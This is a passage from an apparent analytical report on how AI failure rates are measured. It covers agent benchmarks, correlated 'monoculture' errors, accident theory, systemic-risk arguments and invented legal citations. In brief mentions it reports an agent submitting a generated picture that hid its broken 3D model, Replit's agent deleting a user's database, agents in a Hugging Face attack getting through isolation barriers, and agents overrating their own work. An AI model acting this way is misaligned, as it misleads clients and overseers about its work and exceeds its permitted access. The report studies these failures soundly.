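Most uses of AI have no public failure rate because nobody publishes how much people use them. This is true even of Waymo's competitors. American rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that outsiders therefore can't know how often the other companies' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to count involving cars from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving Zoox. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether Zoox was safer or just drove much less.

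A failure rate can look more reliable than it is when the failures and the amount of use come from different sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles that companies reported driving in California, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. That is close to a national figure for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents were not limited to California, as the miles were, and some were near misses or software faults. The paper warns against relying on the comparison.

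Police facial recognition, AI agents and legal work also lack public counts of total use, so their failure rates cannbe calculated. Courts sanction lawyers for invented citations, but no court counts the filings that lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that harms from misuse, such as AI-assisted scams, are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

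Failure rates are even harder to measure for hiring software, because some of the failures are also unknown. An employer can see when it has hired somebody unsuitable, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. It could find out by interviewing a random sample of the people its software turned down. Benefits agencies could similarly have staff recheck a random sample of automated decisions. They already know how many decisions they make, so they would need only the sample to publish an error rate.

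## Controlled tests of AI on whole jobs

When nobody records how often a deployed system fails, researchers can give AI the work themselves and count the failures. They choose the tasks, so they know the total number, and they can compare the results with professionals' work. The best scores published in 2026 range from about 16% to 74%, largely because the tests use different tasks and scoring methods.

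### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the test that comes closest to real paid work. The test's 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. They include designing a ring, redesigning a bathroom and animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and was worth $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

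An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work. Three human judges compare this with the freelancer's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

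The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some of that rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software, so the models themselves have probably improved a lot.

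Many of the early agents' failures were easy to see, such as truncated videos, missing files and childish drawings. Some newer failures are harder to spot. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, but a client who looked only at the attractive picture it submitted might not have noticed, because the picture came from an image generator instead of the 3D model.

An AI judge missed many failures too. The researchers tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, then had it grade the work of two newer ones. Humans passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the AI judge passed 17.9% and 18.8%. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the need to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which current agents do badly. A company that uses one AI system to check another may therefore be relying on two systems with the same weakness.

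### Office work

AI systems look much more capable in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations and take people about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment. In another, a government employee answers a question about a retirement savings plan.

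Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of these comparisons and tying 14%. The combined 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, not the share in which it was correct. An expert may prefer a document with an error because the professional's version was worse, and a document that loses may still be usable.

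OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. Without the total scores, readers can't compare this result with the earlier 74%.

Other researchers test agents in simulated workplaces. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulated a small software company, and the best agent completed 30% of the tasks. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents in *TheAgentCompany* use programs for chat, code, files and project management, and language models play their colleagues. A script checks each stage of a task and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

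That 30% figure is now out of date. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published results from AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 tasks across 40 imitation business apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Fable 5 did best, meeting 48.6% of the objectives without breaking any of the rules it had to follow. A task can have several objectives, so this is not the share of tasks it finished.

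Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks, including extracting figures from a company's annual filing, laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system has failed. Software checks each result against a hidden reference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the late-2026 leaderboard with an average score of 77.4%, counting partial credit, but it fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. Partial credit is a fair measure if a person is going to finish the job, but not otherwise, because a circuit board that is three-quarters right does not work.

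Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, lists no human score beside these results. Many professionals would probably also fail some of the tasks on their first attempt.

### Why the scores differ

| Test | Source of tasks | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8%, mid-2026 |
| GDPval | Professionals wrote them | Wins and ties against a professional | 74%, February 2026 |
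| APEX-Agents | Professionals wrote them | Answers that meet a marking guide | 30%, February 2026 |
| TheAgentCompany | A simulated software company | Tasks completed | 30%, original test |
| AutomationBench-AA | Simulated business apps | Objectives met without breaking a rule | 48.6%, July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional workflows | Tasks fully completed | 45.9%, late 2026 |

The length of the work doesn't explain the differences. The banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents take people about two hours, yet its best score in February was far below GDPval's. Brand and Burnham point to the information the agent receives. GDPval supplies only what the task requires, while APEX-Agents mixes it with files from unrelated projects. APEX-Agents' creators also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires images, video, sound or 3D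 models, which AI systems handle less well than text.

The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. On Snorkel AI's leaderboards, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on scientific workflows, 42.6% on Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets.

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give the agent one set of instructions and grade the result. An employee can ask what the client meant, show a draft and correct it. Leaving out these exchanges is unfair to an agent that would use feedback well, but it also spares agents the difficult job of working out what somebody wants. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, but wouldn't show that AI could replace whole professions.

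An employer can test models more closely against its needs by using its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models this way at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Succeeding often and succeeding reliably

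METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). METR times people on a set of mainly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate.

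In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about four hours. The model could therefore do some tasks that take a person two working days, but it failed about a fifth of those that take half a day.

The figures have since risen. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November, extends the measurements to newer models. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. He gives no success rate, but METR's headline figure is usually the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

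Time horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they barely changed the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, so time horizons are poorly suited to that kind of work.

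A simple calculation shows how a system can be good at every step of a job and still be bad at the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right to finish 95% of such jobs. This calculation fits METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that earlier agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

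The calculation fails if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing correctly rises to 82%. A coding agent can often do this, because running the code reveals many errors. Recovery helps much less when the mistake is an email that has already been sent. Jason Lemkin got his deleted database back because Replit's platform could restore it.

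Mistakes may not be independent either. An agent might misunderstand one assignment in 20, get every step of it wrong, and make no other mistakes. It would also get 95% of its steps right, but it would finish 95% of its assignments.

Some evidence suggests that agents can recover with help. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent criticised each draft and the first revised it. It doesn't report how much they improved.

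Repeating the same task also helps separate reliable success from luck. IBTimes UK reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would imply 91% accuracy on a single attempt. If the model instead always failed the same questions and got the rest right, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5%. At the same overall error rate, an employer would prefer a model that always fails the same questions, because the employer could learn which ones to give to a person.

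### Research work

AI companies use agents for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successes on these longer tasks still needed a person to step in.

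Success rates again varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the improvement may also come from a change in the tasks assigned. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff might have given the agents different tasks as the models got better. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

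Naam uses such data to argue that METR's charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. By his estimate, agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's trend to current models give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of that gap arises because METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam accepts that a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, which could shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. His figures also depend on how he adjusts for vague or impossible tasks. But the remaining gap is plausible, because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and checkable answers, and plenty of office work has neither.

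Open-ended research is harder still. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one of them wasn't sure the advantage would last. People may overrate their own judgment, but METR's November tests also suggest that people are better at this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

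A likely reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, where software can check an answer. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because people may disagree for years about whether it was good.

### Which claims of incapacity still hold

Some claims about what AI cannot do are out of date, including the claim that it can only produce short answers or fragments of code. *TheAgentCompany* concluded in 2024 that agents could not yet do difficult tasks with many steps. Agents now complete some software tasks that take people days, and a few freelance projects to a standard that clients would accept.

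Claims about reliability have held up better. In March 2025 METR wrote that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. The best models have improved enormously since, but in July 2026 they still missed more than half of their objectives in simulated office software. Agents also still judge their own work poorly, and in research, the evidence suggests that they are worse at choosing worthwhile work than at carrying it out.

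The worry about AI being given jobs it can't do is therefore well supported when an organisation hands over varied professional work and nobody checks the results. It is much less supported when the work is narrow or a person can easily check it. A model that fails 84% of freelance projects might still be excellent at sorting phone calls, the job Commonwealth Bank gave its voice bot.

High scores don't show that a deployment is sound either. The Remote Labor Index doesn't cover customer service, because it excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients. A GDPval score wouldn't have shown whether New York City's chatbot would state the city's rules on tips correctly. An organisation has to test the version it plans to use on cases like its own, together with the checks its staff will actually make.

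A test also needs enough cases to establish the required level of reliability. A system that fails 2.4% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 122 tasks in a test. If a benefits agency then used that system for 100,000 decisions, about 2,400 would be wrong.

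## How separate failures could add up to systemic harm

Separate failures become systemic harm only if they accumulate faster than people fix them, harm the same people, cause one another, or weaken the checks that used to catch them.

*Small harms can add up.* If a chatbot wastes five minutes for each of ten million people, together they lose the equivalent of more than 400 years of full-time work, though few would complain. This can happen whenever a system is widely used and nobody corrects its errors. It is a net harm only if the losses exceed the benefits, since the same chatbot may save other people ten minutes.

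*Many systems can fail on the same cases.* This is called correlated failure, and it usually happens because the systems share a model, data or a supplier. It does the most damage when the people affected have no alternative that works differently.

*One failure can cause another.* Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly flags a woman for fraud, a credit agency copies the flag, and a landlord's software then rejects her for her credit score. This can happen only if one system's output feeds into another and nobody checks it in between. If each error causes 0.5 further errors on average, 100 original errors become 200 in total. At 0.9 they become 1,000, and at 1 or more the total keeps growing unless something stops it.

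*People can lose the skill or trust that used to catch errors.* Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a year and staff catch 90% of them, so 100 get through. A better version makes only 500, but the staff are now out of practice and catch 60%, so 200 get through and the harm doubles even though the AI has improved. This can happen only if the AI takes over the work that kept staff skilled, still makes some mistakes, and has no other check on its output. Similarly, nurses who have heard hundreds of false alarms may stop trusting them and ignore a real one.

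### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have studied correlated failure the most, under the name "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to different systems built from similar parts.

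Suppose 10,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 5% of them:

| | Employers err independently | Employers share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected at least once | About 4,000 | 500 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | Almost certainly none | 500 |

If errors are independent, an applicant's chance of ten wrongful rejections is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With a shared model, it is 5%. The average is half a wrongful rejection per applicant either way, but independent errors leave thousands of people each missing a single opportunity, while a shared model leaves 500 people missing all of them. An employer that audited its own hiring couldn't detect the difference, because it would find the same 5% error rate in both cases.

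Human employers' mistakes aren't independent either, because employers share prejudices and look for similar qualifications. But some employers are more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants could still try fairer firms. They also note that 700 companies used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue. Clients can customise such software, so companies that share a supplier may still make different decisions.

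Bommasani and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance predicts. If two employers shared a model with a 5% error rate, both would fail the same 5% of people, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent, so the ratio would be 20.

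The researchers tested whether shared training data raises this score. Using US census records, they trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, had health insurance and was poor. In one version all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from different people's. The error rates were nearly the same, but with shared records there were generally more people whom every model got wrong. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one were less likely to fail on the same pictures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

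Kleinberg and Raghavan worry that monoculture can also hurt employers. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm's interviewers rank her first 60% of the time and last otherwise. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The firms choose in random order.

If both firms use interviewers who err independently, each has a 42% chance of hiring her. If one firm buys the algorithm, its chance rises to 56% and its rival's falls to 36%. The rival then does better by buying it too, which leaves each firm with a 40% chance. Both firms end up worse off than when they started, even though each made a sensible decision, because she no longer gets a second, independent assessment if the algorithm makes a mistake.

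Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings behave, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators but still produces this trap. A much better algorithm avoids the trap. If the one in the example recognised the applicant 90% of the time, both firms would gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose this way and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

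### How alike today's models are

Using different models would solve the problem if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time.

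More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes overall but increase the number of people whom every model fails. If two models each fail 10% of people and a fifth of those failures overlap, both fail the same 2%. If better models each fail 5% but three-fifths of the failures overlap, both fail the same 3%. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving the models mostly did not reduce shared failures.

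Models that make similar errors are also worse at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of its letters, a reviewer that misses one in ten of those mistakes lets 1% of letters go out wrong. A reviewer that is prone to most of the same mistakes as the writer, and misses six in ten, lets 6% go out wrong.

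Kim and colleagues also simulated firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable.

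In a second simulation, however, each firm had to hire one person, and applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Monoculture may therefore leave total employment unchanged and still seriously harm the people it excludes, especially if the same people are rejected every time they look for work.

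In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it.

Most of that rise seems to come from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want. Age bias is harder to defend, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58 but 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35, although the researchers had changed only names and graduation dates. Bone and colleagues gave the models short profiles instead of full CVs, so they can't say how many real applicants this affects.

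### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine faster than people can understand them. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to pause or improvise. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

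Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was manageable alone. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. He also thought managers of such systems face contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

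Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers replied by studying organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting one's own mistakes. These organisations also met both of Perrow's demands. A carrier runs on strict rank in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. Perrow's defenders answered that a good record can be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented a series of near misses with American nuclear weapons, which many people had thought were very well controlled.

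Perrow's theory fits few of the AI failures in this report. New York's business chatbot was loosely coupled, because a shop owner had time to check its answer and the city could switch it off without stopping any other service. It failed for a simple reason: nobody had tested it properly. Replit's coding agent was more tightly coupled to the data it deleted, since its command took effect at once, but that failure also had a simple cause. The attack on Hugging Face fits the theory better. Hundreds of agents exchanged messages that their developer had not planned for, and got through barriers meant to isolate them. Automated trading is also a good candidate, because programs react to one another's trades faster than people can follow.

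The theory may fit more deployments as companies connect agents to one another and let them act without approval. Both are design choices, so a company can loosen the coupling by adding a delay, a spending limit or a way to undo an action.

The research on reliable organisations mostly shows what AI deployments lack. New York's technology office rejected structured testing, and Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before it had learned how its voice bot changed the work. Waymo is closer to a reliable organisation because it measures its failures and responds quickly, but its fixes have not always worked. Even an excellent company can do only so much. An aircraft carrier's captain is responsible for the whole ship, but no one is responsible for the combined effect when ten employers buy similar software, or when one company's agent acts on another's mistake.

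### Kasirzadeh's path to catastrophe

Most arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, involve a superintelligent system that takes over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary AI harms could lead to the same end by accumulating. The argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of them catastrophic.
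2. The disruptions spread along particular connections, for example from labour markets to politics.
3. They meet and amplify one another through cascades of errors and feedback loops. A government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, for instance, and respond with more surveillance.
4. Institutions gradually lose their ability to correct themselves, so each new disruption does more damage.
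5. An event that a healthy society would have survived triggers a collapse from which nobody can recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have become tools for hackers, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

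Much of the argument is plausible, since failures spread through connected systems and distrust makes emergencies harder to manage. Kasirzadeh also compares the process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the global disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show that damage can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines, money and knowledge. To show that a collapse would be permanent, Kasirzadeh would need to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

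Harm can be systemic without being permanent, however, and Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version in which accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. The fourth step matters most for that version, because a society that keeps correcting its failures will not grow steadily more fragile. Kasirzadeh describes how the ability to correct failures might fade but doesn't measure whether it is fading. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need ways to identify dangerous thresholds, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find them.

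The scenario also relies heavily on misuse, including propaganda, bioterrorism and the final cyberattack. Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would only partly support the worry about AI being given jobs it can't do.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two computer scientists at Princeton University, takes the opposing view. It uses "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. The phrase is meant as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

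Their case rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, its development into products, early adoption, and the longer period in which people adapt to it. A language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and a test of the model doesn't show whether the product is useful. He expects the full effects to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defends this view and attributes the delay partly to the time companies need to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

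If this is right, the disruptions Kasirzadeh describes arrive slowly enough for institutions to deal with them one at a time. Some of the failures already described are evidence of this kind of correction. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate its customer, New York closed its chatbot under a new mayor, and Epic revised its sepsis model after outside researchers tested it on hospital records. None of these corrections required anyone to foresee how every AI system in society would interact.

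On this view, correlated failure might also stay limited because organisations adopt AI at different times and adapt it to their own work. They will therefore be less alike than laboratory comparisons suggest, and late adopters can learn from early ones. The defence published by the Knight First Amendment Institute favours resilience over attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Such attempts depend on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads protection across many separate defences, so society can lose one without collapsing.

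Speed is the most disputed part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems each week. This is strong evidence against the claim that adoption is slow, but weaker evidence against the claim that reliance is growing slowly, because asking a chatbot for recipes is very different from letting it decide who receives benefits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, so a slow start can't show that AI will resemble earlier technologies.

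Failures can also accumulate when adoption is slow. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but skills fade slowly too, and a hospital might not notice the loss until its last experienced staff retire. Correction also isn't automatic. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's defence of the normal technology view, policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or they will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The view is therefore partly a forecast that people will do this work.

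### What would favour each side

A rising number of AI failures fits both views, since use is rising too. These measurements would separate them better:

| What to measure | Favours accumulation | Favours correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first report of a failure to a lasting repair | Grows | Shrinks |
| Errors that pass from one organisation to another | A growing share | A small or falling share |
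| People whom every available system fails | More, even as average accuracy improves | Fewer |
| Staff performance with the AI switched off | Worse than before adoption | About as good as before |

Organisations could already measure whether their staff are losing skills. A hospital could have its radiologists read a set of old scans without AI each year and compare the results with those from before it bought the software. Counting the people whom every system fails is harder, because someone has to compare decisions across competing companies. Bone and colleagues propose that central regulators do this through standard audits.

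Both sides could also be right, but about different settings. Failures are more likely to be corrected where unhappy customers can leave, and more likely to accumulate where people have no alternative, as when every employer in a town screens applicants with similar software.

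## Signs that failures have already added up

The best-documented candidates for systemic harm are invented legal citations, wrongly raised benefit debts, language models that make the same mistakes, and doctors who may have lost skill by relying on AI. To count as systemic, the harm in each case must exceed the sum of the incidents. A thousand fake citations that judges catch and ignore would not meet this test. They would meet it if judges could no longer trust what they read, because every case would then become slower and more expensive, including those in which nobody used AI.

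### Invented citations

In June 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, now the best-known public list of such cases, has an early entry on this one.

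Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions involving material that AI systems made up. It had about 160 cases in July 2025, 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, and discussed it in more than a passing remark. He also includes, as exceptions, some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He doesn't count fake citations that no judge noticed.

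The number of new cases each quarter seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Earlier in the year, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* used the same database but described the problem as accelerating, because the 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the 526 in all of 2025.

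Some of the recent drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Judging by the current figures, courts had decided roughly 1,600 of the listed cases by mid-May, but the list contained only 1,455 at the time. A similar shortfall today would explain much of the drop between the first and third quarters.

Even the full list is small compared with the number of lawsuits. American federal trial courts receive more than 250,000 civil cases a year, and state courts receive tens of millions of cases. If all 574 cases from the first half of 2026 had been federal civil cases, they would have made up fewer than one in 200 of those filed in that period. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". But the comparison can't give an error rate, because many lawsuits involve no AI and many fake citations probably go unnoticed.

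Most of those caught aren't lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries involving people representing themselves among the database's 1,492 American entries, and 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of its entries as self-represented, though it includes suspected and disputed cases. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be less able to spot a fake case, and may have no better source of help.

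Scientific papers have a known total, which the court lists lack. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team took 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing and used software to check 21.6 million references against publication databases. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 86% were fictitious.

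That is good evidence that the rate has risen, and much better than a growing list of cases, but it doesn't show that AI invented every one of the references. The problem is also concentrated, as 27 papers with at least five suspect references apiece together accounted for more than a third of the total.

The increase is surprising because the newest models rarely invent references. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports that researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 newer models and found that invented references had almost vanished, although nobody has peer-reviewed their analysis. Topaz attributes the increase to more people using language models, including older ones. Papers also take months to publish, so some of the fake references appearing in 2026 probably came from models that have since been replaced.

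### When an invention enters a ruling

A fake citation that a judge catches mostly harms the person who filed it. The Indian case *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is more serious because a tribunal used invented precedents in its own reasoning, and an appeal tribunal then repeated them.

In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal relied on a quotation about guarantors that does not appear in the judgment it cited, as The Indian Express' *AI hallucinated judgments* explains. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had asked the tribunal to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed the bank's loan to a company that later defaulted. Essel argued, among other things, that a 2017 letter renewing the loan didn't mention the guarantee. The tribunal used the quotation to help reject this argument. It granted the bank's request and recorded a default of 874 million rupees, about $10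 million.

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) lists six faulty precedents. Three did not exist, two were real cases with invented passages, and the sixth had both an invented passage and a citation from a different case. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal listed all six in September 2025 without noticing anything wrong.

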